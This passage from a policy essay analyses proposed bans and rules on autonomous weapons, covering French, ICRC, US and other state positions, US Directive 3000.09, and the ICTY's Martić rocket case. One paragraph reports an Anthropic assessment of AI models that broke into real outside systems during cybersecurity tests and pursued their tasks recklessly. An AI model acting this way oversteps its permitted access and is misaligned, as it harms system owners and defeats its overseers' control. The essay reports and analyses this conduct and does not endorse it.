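Learning during a mission causes a different difficulty. The artillery-hunting swarm described earlier still has orders to attack artillery on the third day, but it has retrained itself and now attacks fuel tankers because its software recognises them as artillery. A lawyer could say that the swarm never modified its mission framework, but others could reasonably say that it had, because its targets changed. The French committee warned that a system which learns during a mission, without proper control over what it learns, could behave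 in unwanted ways "outside the intended framework of use". It did not recommend a ban on such learning and asked only that the armed forces clearly specify the conditions for it.

### Whether any known weapon qualifies

No publicly known weapon appears to meet the French definition or the older British one. In 2017 the British ministry said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist, and in 2021 the French committee cited similar statements about weapons that would meet the French definition. Weapons now in service can be highly autonomous in the ordinary sense, but people have fixed their targets in advance. Watts reported that the Phalanx can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision once someone has put it in automatic mode. It does not switch to other kinds of target when there are no incoming threats. Israel's Harpy, similarly, searches for enemy radars.

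The Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, is a harder case. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that these munitions had been used in Libya and were programmed to attack targets without a data link to their operator. The manufacturer disputes this. Even if the panel was right, people would have programmed in the kinds of target to attack, so the munition would not have set its own goals. The lack of a data link also does not put a weapon completely outside human control. If it did, an ordinary artillery shell would be completely outside human control once fired.

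The absence of such weapons probably has little to do with technology. A programmer could have written the truck-adding rule decades ago, and it would satisfy the French definition if no commander had validated it. Outsiders also cannot easily be sure what exists. Watts pointed out that they generally cannot verify the operator's part in authorising a strike, and a rule that widens a target list would be even harder for them to detect.

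General-purpose AI systems, which are not weapons, provide some evidence that software can pursue an assigned task beyond the limits its users intended. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

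### Renouncing weapons that no army wants

Armies have good reasons not to want a weapon that ignores its orders. The British ministry wrote in 2017 that commanders and politicians were "highly unlikely to want" fully autonomous systems, because these could limit their own decisions. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) objected that Britain's promise not to acquire them could "appear progressive" while leaving it free to build weapons with more and more autonomy. The same objection applies to France, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons would still let it develop partially autonomous ones. Its ethics committee recommended further research on these and expected them to help French forces fight enemy swarms and penetrate strong air defences.

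The usual reply is that a clear ban on the extreme case is still worth having, because someone may want the weapon later. The French committee thought that terrorist groups and some countries might seek fully autonomous weapons regardless of the effect on civilians or even their own troops. It considered such weapons possible in the medium term and wanted France to refuse to use, make or export them. A treaty would not stop a terrorist group, but export bans might make the weapons harder for it to get.

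The committee also gave a reason to think some respectable armies might want these weapons. It conceded that, in exceptional cases, a weapon might gain an advantage by overriding its specifications, and that commanders might accept this. Suppose the tank-hunting drone has lost its radio link and finds a missile launcher that is about to leave but is not on its target list. Many commanders would want the drone to attack, and some would ask their engineers for software that allowed it.

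France's definition, taken literally, would forbid that software unless the chain of command had approved the extra target beforehand. An army that accepted the ban would sometimes have to let the launcher escape. The Franco-German test is much easier to meet, because the people who launched the drone could say that it was never completely outside their control.

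## The proposal to ban weapons whose effects cannot be understood or predicted

France's ban would not cover a weapon that operates within its set limits but makes mistakes nobody can foresee. The tank-hunting drone never leaves its square or adds to its target list, yet it may still mistake a combine harvester for a tank. To address this problem, the ICRC (2021) recommended on 12 May 2021 a separate ban, by treaty, on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", whether because of their design or the way people use them.

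The ICRC had been urging limits on autonomous weapons since 2015, but until then it had not said whether states should adopt them as law or only as policy. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 called the change a significant development in the debate.

### What the three verbs require

"Understand", "predict" and "explain" overlap in meaning, and the ICRC did not spell them out fully until March 2024. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* contains a draft treaty clause with two requirements. Users must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, especially what will make it apply force. They must also be able to predict its effects and limit them as IHL requires. A weapon that fails either requirement in any normal or expected circumstances of use would be banned. The clause is therefore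 far wider than China's list, which would apparently ban only weapons with all five listed features.

Understanding a weapon, in the ICRC's sense, means knowing how its sensors work, how its makers defined the target profile, and what could happen where it will be used, including the risk of error or malfunction. A commander can know all this without knowing how to build the weapon. For example, a commander using a loitering munition that targets radars should know which signals it homes in on, whether the radar at a nearby civilian airport emits similar ones, and how often the munition dived at the wrong radar in tests.

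Prediction concerns what will happen after activation. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects. It could hardly ask for more, because it accepts that the user never chooses the exact target, time and place, which makes every autonomous weapon somewhat unpredictable. How many weapons the ban covers therefore depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

Explanation matters mostly after a strike. The ICRC argues that if users cannot say why a weapon struck a particular person or object, nobody can hold them to account for violations. Suppose the tank-hunting drone has destroyed a harvester. Investigators can start to build a case if they can show that its classifier confuses harvesters with tanks in snow and that the commander had been warned. If they can establish only that the classifier's output was "tank", they will struggle to determine whether the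 launch was reckless or the commander was unlucky.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

The ICRC distinguishes unpredictability that engineers build into a weapon from unpredictability that comes from the setting in which soldiers use it. Opaque machine learning causes the first kind, which remains even when the weapon is used over an empty desert. The weapon becomes harder to predict if its program keeps learning after activation, because its targeting parameters may then change, as they did in the swarm that came to attack fuel tankers.

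Changing surroundings can make even a simple weapon unpredictable. The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 gives the example of a bus that stops carrying soldiers and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC expects this problem to grow as armies use weapons over wider areas, on longer missions and against more kinds of target.

Other machines can also make a weapon's effects unpredictable. The ICRC warned in October 2025 of unforeseen interactions between weapon systems, including the enemy's. For example, an army might protect its radars with decoys that start transmitting whenever a radar-hunting munition comes near. If one decoy stands beside a farmhouse, the munition could strike the decoy and destroy the farmhouse, even though both machines worked as designed. Neither side's engineers could have tested the two together.

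The same problem arises inside a swarm, whose drones react to one another. The ICRC says that people can know the performance of complex swarms only as probabilities, and that complex swarms that rely on machine learning would therefore likely be indiscriminate by nature. This goes a little too far, because gunners also rely on probabilities. Their firing tables show how widely shells will scatter around the aim point, and that does not make a howitzer an indiscriminate weapon. The better argument is that nobody may be able to draw up such a table for a swarm, because the drones can meet one another, the enemy and the terrain in too many combinations to test.

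The ICRC has not always been clear about how many weapons its ban would cover. In an undated statement after a GGE meeting, it said the ban would cover weapons that continue to learn their targets during use, and might cover every autonomous weapon controlled by machine learning. In a 2024 speech, the president of the ICRC said "opaque machine learning algorithms" must not control force in armed conflict. A ban on weapons that learn during use would cover the retraining swarm but not the tank-hunting drone. A ban on opaque machine learning would cover both, along with most new weapons that recognise their targets by camera.

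### Which states took up the idea

Many governments already wanted weapons to be understandable and predictable before the ICRC proposed its ban, though they usually treated these qualities as part of human control. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic analysed the GGE's meeting of September 2020, which 56 of the CCW's 125 parties attended. They found that at least 12 states stressed explainability and that many stressed predictability and reliability. Argentina wanted the people who activate and monitor a weapon to know its characteristics precisely and to be able to explain its errors afterwards. The chair wrote that operators need "sufficient knowledge and understanding" of a system to be confident that it will work as intended in a particular attack.

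Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that by December 2021 ten states had called for a new CCW protocol that would ban, among others, autonomous weapons "lacking sufficient predictability, foreseeability". Seven were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay), and the other three were Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone.

The following year, eight of the ten proposed a treaty text with Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria. That text, Argentina and ten other states' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), does not mention predictability or explainability. It would prohibit an autonomous weapon if its autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control and if its use does not comply with the principles of IHL or the dictates of public conscience. Because both conditions must be met, a weapon that nobody can predict would not be banned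 if people could still use it lawfully and without offending public conscience.

The draft might cover some unpredictable weapons indirectly. Its definition of meaningful human control includes operators' ability to "effectively supervise" a weapon and abort its operation, and one could argue that operators cannot effectively supervise a machine they do not understand. But the draft does not prohibit weapons because they learn. If self-learning changed a weapon's effects or use, the state would have to review the weapon again and could keep it if it passed.

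The next version of the draft had more sponsors but no clearer language. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 14 sponsors for it, the original 11 plus Colombia, Palestine and Peru. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, Austria, Palestine and Pakistan also submitted proposals that year to prohibit weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control.

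Some governments were more direct when they wrote to the UN Secretary-General in 2024. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) summarises 58 submissions from states and groups of states. Austria wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects "cannot be adequately explained, predicted or sufficiently controlled". Chile wanted to ban both unpredictable systems and systems whose "decisions" nobody can explain. Cuba asked for a ban on any "unpredictable" system and on any system that prevents people from establishing who was responsible for a violation. Costa Rica called for explainability to counteract biases that might cause a weapon to discriminate against vulnerable groups.

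Those wordings differ in practice. Austria's "or" suggests that one failing is enough for a ban, but its test concerns effects, so an opaque weapon with well-understood effects might be allowed. Chile's wording would ban that weapon if nobody could explain its individual outputs. Cuba's might allow it, as long as investigators could still trace responsibility to a person.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the states that favour this ban. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 58 submissions in 2024, 47 supported prohibitions or regulations, 36 supported a standard of human control and 12 mentioned the need for a ban on weapons that target people, but it gave no figure for unpredictable weapons. Adding Austria, Chile and Cuba to the ten states of 2021 gives thirteen that have asked for the ban at some point, and the true number is probably higher. By August 2026,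 Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. This shows broad support for starting talks, but those states may not support every paragraph of the text.

Because the GGE needs consensus, its conclusions also understate support. In its undated statement, the ICRC reported that a chair's draft had required systems to be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. Most delegations backed the requirement, but the group's final conclusions left it out.

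### The campaigners' argument from control

Campaign groups support a similar ban, but they base it on a proposed general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They argue that some weapons are too complex for anyone to control. Human Rights Watch wrote that a ban on systems that inherently lack such control should cover complex systems whose machine-learning algorithms would produce "unpredictable or inexplicable effects". Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) also proposes prohibitions and positive obligations that together ensure meaningful human control.

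Supporters argue that people control a weapon when they can bring about the results they intend and prevent those they do not. This requires knowing roughly what the weapon will do after launch. If a system is too complex for its users to know this, they have little control over what happens once they launch it. An abort button does not solve the problem, because users who do not understand the weapon may press it too late, as the swarm's operators did. Article 36 has warned states against thinking that a simple technological fix could satisfy the requirement for control.

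A commander can sometimes control a weapon's effects by controlling its surroundings, without understanding the machine, and the proposal is weak because it assumes otherwise. If an opaque drone has enough fuel for four kilometres and there is nothing within ten kilometres except enemy armour, the commander knows well enough what it can hit. The ICRC's 2024 submission allows for this. It states that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon at every stage, but does require control over its effects in a specific attack. A campaigner could reasonably fear that such empty places are rare and that armies will not keep these weapons there, but that is an argument for strict limits on use as much as for a ban.

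### How much understanding is "sufficient"

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One (2021) that if states took up the ICRC's recommendations, the debate would turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

A fixed threshold is hard to write because the risk a weapon poses depends on where it is used. Suppose the tank-hunting drone mistakes two in every hundred civilian vehicles for tanks. If three civilian vehicles cross its square while it is active, the chance that it misidentifies at least one is about 6 per cent. If fifty cross, the chance is about 64 per cent. The commander understands the drone equally well in both cases, but that understanding might be enough on a deserted plain and is clearly not enough beside a busy road. This is probably why the ICRC wrote of weapons "designed or used" in an unpredictable manner.

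The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, which is often untrue of machine learning. If the classifier cannot recognise harvesters in snow, it may get every harvester in one district wrong and none in the next. An average error rate of two per cent would then be of little use to the commander in either district. Someone who knew about the snow could predict the drone's behaviour much better than someone who knew only the average, so any sensible test of predictability should include some knowledge of how a weapon fails.

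A defender of the ban can reply that commanders and courts already manage to apply words like "excessive" and "feasible" in the law of war. That answers the claim that a vague standard is useless, but each government might still judge its own weapons sufficiently predictable, using test results that outsiders cannot see. The ICRC (2026) says that new rules would bring clarity for developers and spare them costly redesigns, but a manufacturer would not know from the word "sufficiently" what to test or what score to reach.

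Another objection is that commanders have never understood the inner workings of their weapons. Few officers could explain the electronics in a guided missile, but that does not make the missile unlawful. The ICRC's own account of understanding largely answers this objection, because it concerns sensors, target profiles and errors, which an officer can learn about from a good manual. Engineers can write such a manual for an ordinary missile because they know what will set off its fuse. It may be impossible to write one for a weapon that uses machine learning, because the people who trained its classifier may not know everything that will make it report a tank.

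Soldiers are a harder comparison because they are also unpredictable, and nobody proposes to ban them for it. A commander cannot know what a soldier is thinking, and soldiers sometimes do terrible things. But a commander can question a soldier beforehand and ask for an account afterwards, and a court can punish one who breaks the law. Soldiers also tend to make mistakes that other people can imagine. An officer can plan for a tired gunner who might shoot at a civilian truck at dusk, but few officers would think to plan for a weapon that recognises harvesters in October and attacks them after the first snow.

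The ICRC rejects the claim that autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than people do. It says the right comparison is between people using ordinary weapons against targets they choose and people using autonomous weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen. This comparison is fair because people are responsible in both cases. The ICRC also asserts that autonomous weapons make it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. That may well be true of most of them, but it would need evidence for each type of weapon and each place it is used. A ship's gun that reacts faster than a frightened crew could be an exception.

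### Weapons that are opaque but reliable

A weapon's effects can be predictable even when its mechanism is not understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, because long experience had shown what it did. A ship's gun could use an opaque classifier to identify incoming missiles. If the gun had made no serious mistake in thousands of realistic trials, and the navy used it only on the high seas far from air routes, the ship's captain could anticipate its effects very well without knowing how the classifier worked.

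The ICRC writes in its position paper that using a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain would be "tantamount to blind firing". The phrase suits a weapon whose user can do none of these things, but not the ship's gun, whose captain knows what it will probably hit. Whether the ICRC's 2024 clause would ban the gun depends on what counts as explaining how it functions. If it is enough to say that the gun fires at small, fast objects approaching the ship, the clause would not ban it. If somebody must be able to explain why the classifier labelled a particular object a missile, the clause would ban the gun despite its record.

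An anti-vehicle mine has the opposite problem. Even if its mechanism is simple, it fails the requirement about effects when an army leaves it on an open road for years. The same mine might pass inside a fenced and guarded minefield that the army clears afterwards. The truck-adding drone could meet both requirements, on mechanism and effects, if its commander has read the rule. A state that also worried about weapons setting their own goals would therefore need a second prohibition.

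How a reliable weapon works still matters. Test results may not hold in combat, but people who know what a classifier responds to can sometimes foresee where it will fail. Knowledge of the mechanism is therefore useful evidence about effects. That is a reason to demand more of that knowledge where the surroundings are varied or hostile, but not obviously a reason to ban the gun.

By August 2026 the GGE's draft had separate paragraphs on the effects of autonomous weapons and on how predictable and explainable the weapons must be. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the first, which prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also defended the second, which required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, terms that states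 were disputing that year. The ICRC wrote that the two paragraphs together put into practice the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, though governments disagree about how much those rules already forbid.

The ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty and asked for two substantial additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that other autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It did not ask to restore its 2024 clause, which would have banned developing, producing, transferring or using weapons that their users cannot explain. The prohibition it defended in 2026 applied to use and depended on a weapon's effects, so a navy could keep the ship's gun if its captains could anticipate and limit what it would hit.

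## The United States, Russia and others: existing law is enough

In March 2023 the United States and five of its allies accepted a test close to the one the ICRC defended in 2026. They wrote that states may develop an autonomous weapon only if people can anticipate and control its effects in attacks, as distinction and proportionality require. But they presented this as a requirement of existing law. The United States, Russia and a few others go further and oppose any new treaty on these weapons.

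### The draft articles

The test appears in *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a working paper that the United States submitted to the GGE together with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The same six states had tabled a softer document in March 2022. Anand and Puscas describe it as a statement of existing legal requirements followed by non-binding principles and good practices, which each state could apply in its own way. The 2023 version has seven articles, some of them prohibitions, and looks more like a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that its sponsors tabled it again in 2024, joined by new sponsors including Estonia. Under Article 7, the articles neither create legal obligations nor release anyone from existing ones.

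Article 1 lists three things that states must not design an autonomous weapon to do. One is to target civilians or spread terror among them, which no defence ministry would openly order. Another is to conduct attacks that would "invariably" do excessive harm to civilians. Read literally, this ban does not cover a weapon that does excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten.

The remaining prohibition covers attacks that "would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators using the system". This is the nearest the draft comes to addressing weapons that set their own goals. If a drone sent to destroy tanks attacks a bridge instead, one could argue that nobody who launched it is responsible for that attack. But a government can always answer that its commanders are responsible for whatever their weapons do, in which case the prohibition never applies.

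| Article | Existing rule | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully; legal review | Forbidden designs; testing; effects that people can anticipate and control |
| 2 | Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Conditions for relying on an autonomous function |
| 3 | Distinction | "Adequate reliability" in the circumstances of use |
| 4 | Proportionality | Information that a commander should consider |
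| 5 | Precautions | Examples, such as warnings, monitoring or a different time and place |
| 6 | Duties to implement the law and investigate violations | Understandable controls, training and incident reports |
| 7 | None | A statement that the articles do not change the law |

Some of the additions are useful. Under Article 2, whether soldiers may lawfully rely on an autonomous function can depend on how well they expect it to perform, what else they could use and how urgent the situation is. A ship's crew might therefore lawfully rely on a classifier when a missile is ten seconds away, but not rely on the same classifier when they have an hour to identify a distant boat.

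In other places the draft is narrower than the law it restates. The proportionality rule depends on what an attacker should expect, but Article 4 forbids an attack "when the commander has assessed" that the harm will be excessive. Taken alone, those words don't cover a commander who never made an assessment. Article 5 omits the duties to verify targets and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, although both are especially hard to meet with a weapon that picks its own targets. The sponsors can't have meant to abolish these duties, and Article 7 preserves them, but an officer trained only on the seven articles might still not learn of them.

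Under Article 5, commanders also "may need to consider" using an autonomous weapon if that would be a feasible way to spare civilians, a provision that campaigners for a ban are unlikely to welcome.

Article 1 of the draft is aimed at systems that nobody can use lawfully "under any circumstances". The tank-hunting drone and the truck-adding drone imagined in earlier sections fall outside that description, because each could operate lawfully over an empty desert. The swarm that retrains itself between sorties probably fails the draft's test on effects, because its owners cannot anticipate what it will attack on the third day and no engineer checks it. The draft is considerably stricter on this point than China's list, which allows the swarm.

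The draft calls only for controls that operators can readily understand, and for training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. It does not require anyone to be able to explain a weapon's output. It does not mention weapons that change their own task or keep learning, and it has no separate rule for weapons that target people. Under the draft, developers should consider limits on target types, area and duration. The draft also lacks a general requirement of human control, although the GGE accepted in its 2023 report, which the ICRC quotes, that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law".

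### Three claims about existing law

A diplomat who says that existing law covers autonomous weapons may mean that it applies to them, that it already prohibits the worst of them, or that states need no new law. Many governments that want a treaty accept that the law applies and prohibits some weapons, but they don't think this is enough.

Nobody in the Geneva talks seriously disputes that IHL applies. That is the first of the 11 guiding principles, and Le Poidevin (2026) treated it as common ground in a March Reuters report, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

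States also agree that the law prohibits some autonomous weapons, but not on which ones. The six states mean a weapon that nobody could use lawfully anywhere. The ICRC judges a weapon by its normal or expected use, a test that is much easier to fail. The seven European states of 2022 thought that any weapon completely outside human control was already unlawful.

Far fewer states say that no new law is needed. Le Poidevin named Russia and the United States among those that oppose binding instruments because they consider existing law sufficient. By November 2026, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. A state can sponsor the American draft and still want a treaty, since none of the draft's seven articles rules one out.

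Russia's opposition is the most thorough. It has argued in its submissions to the talks that IHL needs no modernisation to deal with these weapons, and that each state should decide for itself how to control them. Its working definition also excludes munitions, and so arguably every loitering munition. Jurist reported that at the November Review Conference Russia cited its 2024 paper, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States favoured voluntary norms at the same meeting, a position that at least gives other governments a text to hold it to.

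Israel, like the United States, stresses the possible benefits of autonomous functions. Its delegates have told the GGE that these functions can make attacks more precise, and that people can exercise judgement at several stages of a weapon's life as well as at the moment of a strike.

India objects mostly to the timing of a binding instrument, which it has called premature while states lack a shared understanding of the weapons. It could therefore support a treaty later without contradicting itself, which would be harder for Russia. India also wants the work to stay in the CCW, and its diplomats have worried that new controls could widen the technology gap between states.

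Turkey has raised a similar difficulty with banning weapons that states have not defined. It makes and exports armed drones, including the Kargu-2, so it has a commercial interest in how those weapons are defined. It joined the consensus of September 2026, but with reservations.

"Existing law" also means different things for different governments. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey never joined Additional Protocol I. Customary law still binds them to distinction and proportionality, but they have no treaty duty to review new weapons. The United States reviews them as a matter of policy. Russia and the five American allies that co-sponsored the draft all joined the protocol. Israel and Japan both say they will comply with existing law, but Japan's commitment covers more because it is a party to the protocol.

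### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly cannot make binding law on weapons, but its votes show how governments' positions have changed. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The First Committee's vote in November had recorded 164 in favour. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against the December resolution, while China, Israel and Turkey abstained. The United States voted in favour although it opposes a treaty, so a vote for these resolutions does not necessarily mean support for a treaty.

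A second resolution, in December 2024, arranged consultations in New York in May 2025. It passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia again voted against, this time with Belarus and North Korea, and India switched to abstaining.

The United States, which had written the most detailed account of what existing law requires, changed sides in 2025 after a change of administration. It voted against a resolution asking the GGE to finish its own draft account. The First Committee had approved the resolution in November, and the full Assembly passed it in December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia also voted against it, as did Israel, which had abstained before. Overall support had hardly fallen.

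### American policy

The United States has regulated its own autonomous weapons since November 2012 through Directive 3000.09. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and was still the most recent update in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike.

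The directive treats weapons that exceed their orders more strictly than the draft articles do. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input. The truck-adding drone would probably break this rule if its commander wanted to attack only tanks. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised guns that defend crewed ships. These officials can waive the review for urgent military need. The news site Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing these weapons.

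All this is policy, and the United States can change it without other countries' consent. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the GGE adopted its report in Geneva. The Pentagon appears not to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

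The memorandum gives some idea of what a new directive should contain. It calls for military AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. A weapon that replaced its commander's objectives with others would be poorly steerable. The memorandum does not call for systems whose outputs people can explain.

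Analysts also want the revision to address the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that people still apply the definition only to the drone or munition, and that it should also cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favored updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

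The Pentagon has made the question of what is lawful more urgent. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, a supplier cannot refuse a use merely because it considers a weapon too unpredictable. It would have to show that the use was illegal, and the dispute in Geneva is partly about whether such uses are illegal.

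A Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". At best, this describes the military's practice rather than its rules, because the directive allows weapons that select and engage targets with nobody in the loop at that moment.

Some American legislators want firmer rules. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that would turn the directive's review process into law. Weapons would have to allow human intervention and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would make the weapons somewhat more explainable. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and it was unclear whether Congress would pass the Senate text.

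The armed forces are going ahead before the outcome is known. The Pentagon aims to have a new four-star command for drones and other uncrewed systems in initial operation by 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Whether restating the law is enough

Supporters of existing law point out that its main rules do not mention technology. A rule against attacking civilians still applies when someone invents a better sensor, whereas rules about particular machines often become obsolete. In 1899 several powers agreed to ban dropping explosives from balloons for five years, but when the ban came up for renewal in 1907, many major military powers declined to join. Senator Mike Rounds made a related point about American AI policy, telling NOTUS that six months after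 anyone writes it, "it's outdated because of new innovations".

They also argue that autonomy could save civilian lives. A munition that examines its target again in the last second might recognise a school bus and steer into a field, which an artillery shell cannot do. This is a good reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but it has less force against the two-tier approach, whose supporters would ban only some of them. A weapon that reliably avoids school buses is predictable in the respect that matters most, and would probably not be banned under the ICRC's test on effects. The six states say only that the technologies "could be used to improve the protection of civilians", and testing would have to show whether a given weapon does.

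The worry about a premature ban is more practical. States that negotiate before they understand a technology may outlaw useful defences by accident, and a consensus body will find it hard to correct the text. Members can also leave a ban when they feel threatened. Le Poidevin mentions the European countries that recently left the landmine treaty over threats from Russia. An agreement on autonomous weapons could lose members for the same reason, particularly if Russia stayed outside it. But this is an argument about which treaty to write, and it doesn't show that existing law is already enough.

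The main problem with relying on existing law is that states can all endorse the same rule but apply it differently. Suppose two governments review the tank-hunting drone. One approves it because it could be used lawfully somewhere, such as in the desert. The other rejects it because it could not be used lawfully on the farmland where its army expects to fight. Both will tell the GGE that they comply with existing law, and nobody will notice that they disagree because neither publishes its review.

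General rules also give engineers little guidance on how reliable a weapon must be. Article 3 of the draft requires "adequate reliability". Suppose engineers cut the drone's rate of mistaking civilian vehicles for tanks from two in a hundred to two in a thousand. If fifty civilian vehicles cross its square, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one misidentification falls from about 64 per cent to about 10 per cent. Neither the draft nor the rule it restates specifies whether that is reliable enough.

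Austria argues that specific rules would bring legal clarity. Its 2023 working paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts sets out conditions that would enable a person to make the judgements required before a lawful attack. For example, the people authorising an attack must limit the weapon's duration, area and number of engagements enough to judge the likely outcome. They must also be able to adjust, interrupt or deactivate the weapon if it would otherwise continue outside the situation they assessed.

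An engineer can do more with Austria's wording than with "adequate reliability", because it calls for a clock, a boundary, a counter and a way to stop the weapon. It also covers the drone that adds trucks to its targets, since a commander who assessed an attack on tanks has not assessed one on trucks. Still, Austria sets no number of hours or square kilometres, and "to the extent necessary" leaves nearly as much to judgement as the American wording does. A treaty would probably not give engineers a permitted error rate either, but it could settle which questions a commander must be able to answer before launch and make them the same for every state that joined.

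Restating law without adding to it can be useful. In 2022 Britain proposed a manual modelled partly on the Montreux Document, which sets out what existing law requires of states that deal with private military companies in war. Such a document works best when governments agree on a rule and want help applying it. On autonomous weapons they disagree about the rule itself, since some would reject a weapon only if it could never be used lawfully and others would reject it for failing in ordinary use. A restatement would have to choose between these readings, and governments that held the other one would have reason to call the result new law.

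## The Zagreb rocket attack and the rule against indiscriminate weapons

Judges have rarely had to choose between those two readings. The case that came closest concerned an unguided artillery rocket with no autonomy. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court, tried Milan Martić for ordering a rocket attack on Zagreb, the Croatian capital, among many other crimes. Its judges had to decide whether anyone could have aimed the rocket at a particular target in a city.

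### The attack

Martić was president of the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb state inside Croatia. On 1 May 1995 Croatian forces began an offensive to retake part of Krajina. Krajina's army responded by moving a unit armed with the M-87 Orkan, a self-propelled rocket launcher, to within about 50 kilometres of Zagreb.

According to the trial judgment, ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007), rockets hit the city centre and a village beside the airport without warning on the morning of 2 May. They struck a school and a tram, killed five people and injured at least 160. Around midday on 3 May, more rockets landed near the national theatre and a children's hospital, killing two people and injuring 54. One of the dead was a police bomb-disposal technician who was trying to defuse an unexploded bomblet outside the hospital.

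Martić said repeatedly in public that he had given the order. His army reported that on 2 May it had fired at the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport. The judges found that of these targets it had hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park.

The Orkan's main military purpose is to attack soldiers and armoured vehicles. Each rocket fired at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets of 420 pellets each, or about 121,000 pellets in all. The rocket releases its bomblets 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground, and they land across about two hectares. A pellet can kill someone up to ten metres away. At the maximum range of 50 kilometres, the rocket may release its bomblets about a kilometre from the intended point, in any direction. The unit fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away.

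### The odds of hitting a barracks

Suppose the crew had aimed at the middle of a barracks 200 metres square, and that a rocket was equally likely to burst above any point within a kilometre of the aim point. The barracks covers 0.04 square kilometres of that circle's 3.14, so about 1.3 per cent of rockets would burst above it. Including near misses that would scatter a few bomblets over the barracks raises the figure to only about 4 per cent. Real rockets usually cluster around the aim point, so the true odds were probably somewhat better, though still poor.

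A radius of one kilometre matches the evidence well. The ICTY's appeal judgment in *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2008) cites an expert's calculation that the errors of a rocket fired from 49 kilometres would form an ellipse reaching 972 metres from the centre along one axis and 1,032 metres along the other. This ellipse has almost the same area as a circle with a one-kilometre radius. The defence ministry complex, which measured 300 by 400 metres, would fill just under 4 per cent of the ellipse.

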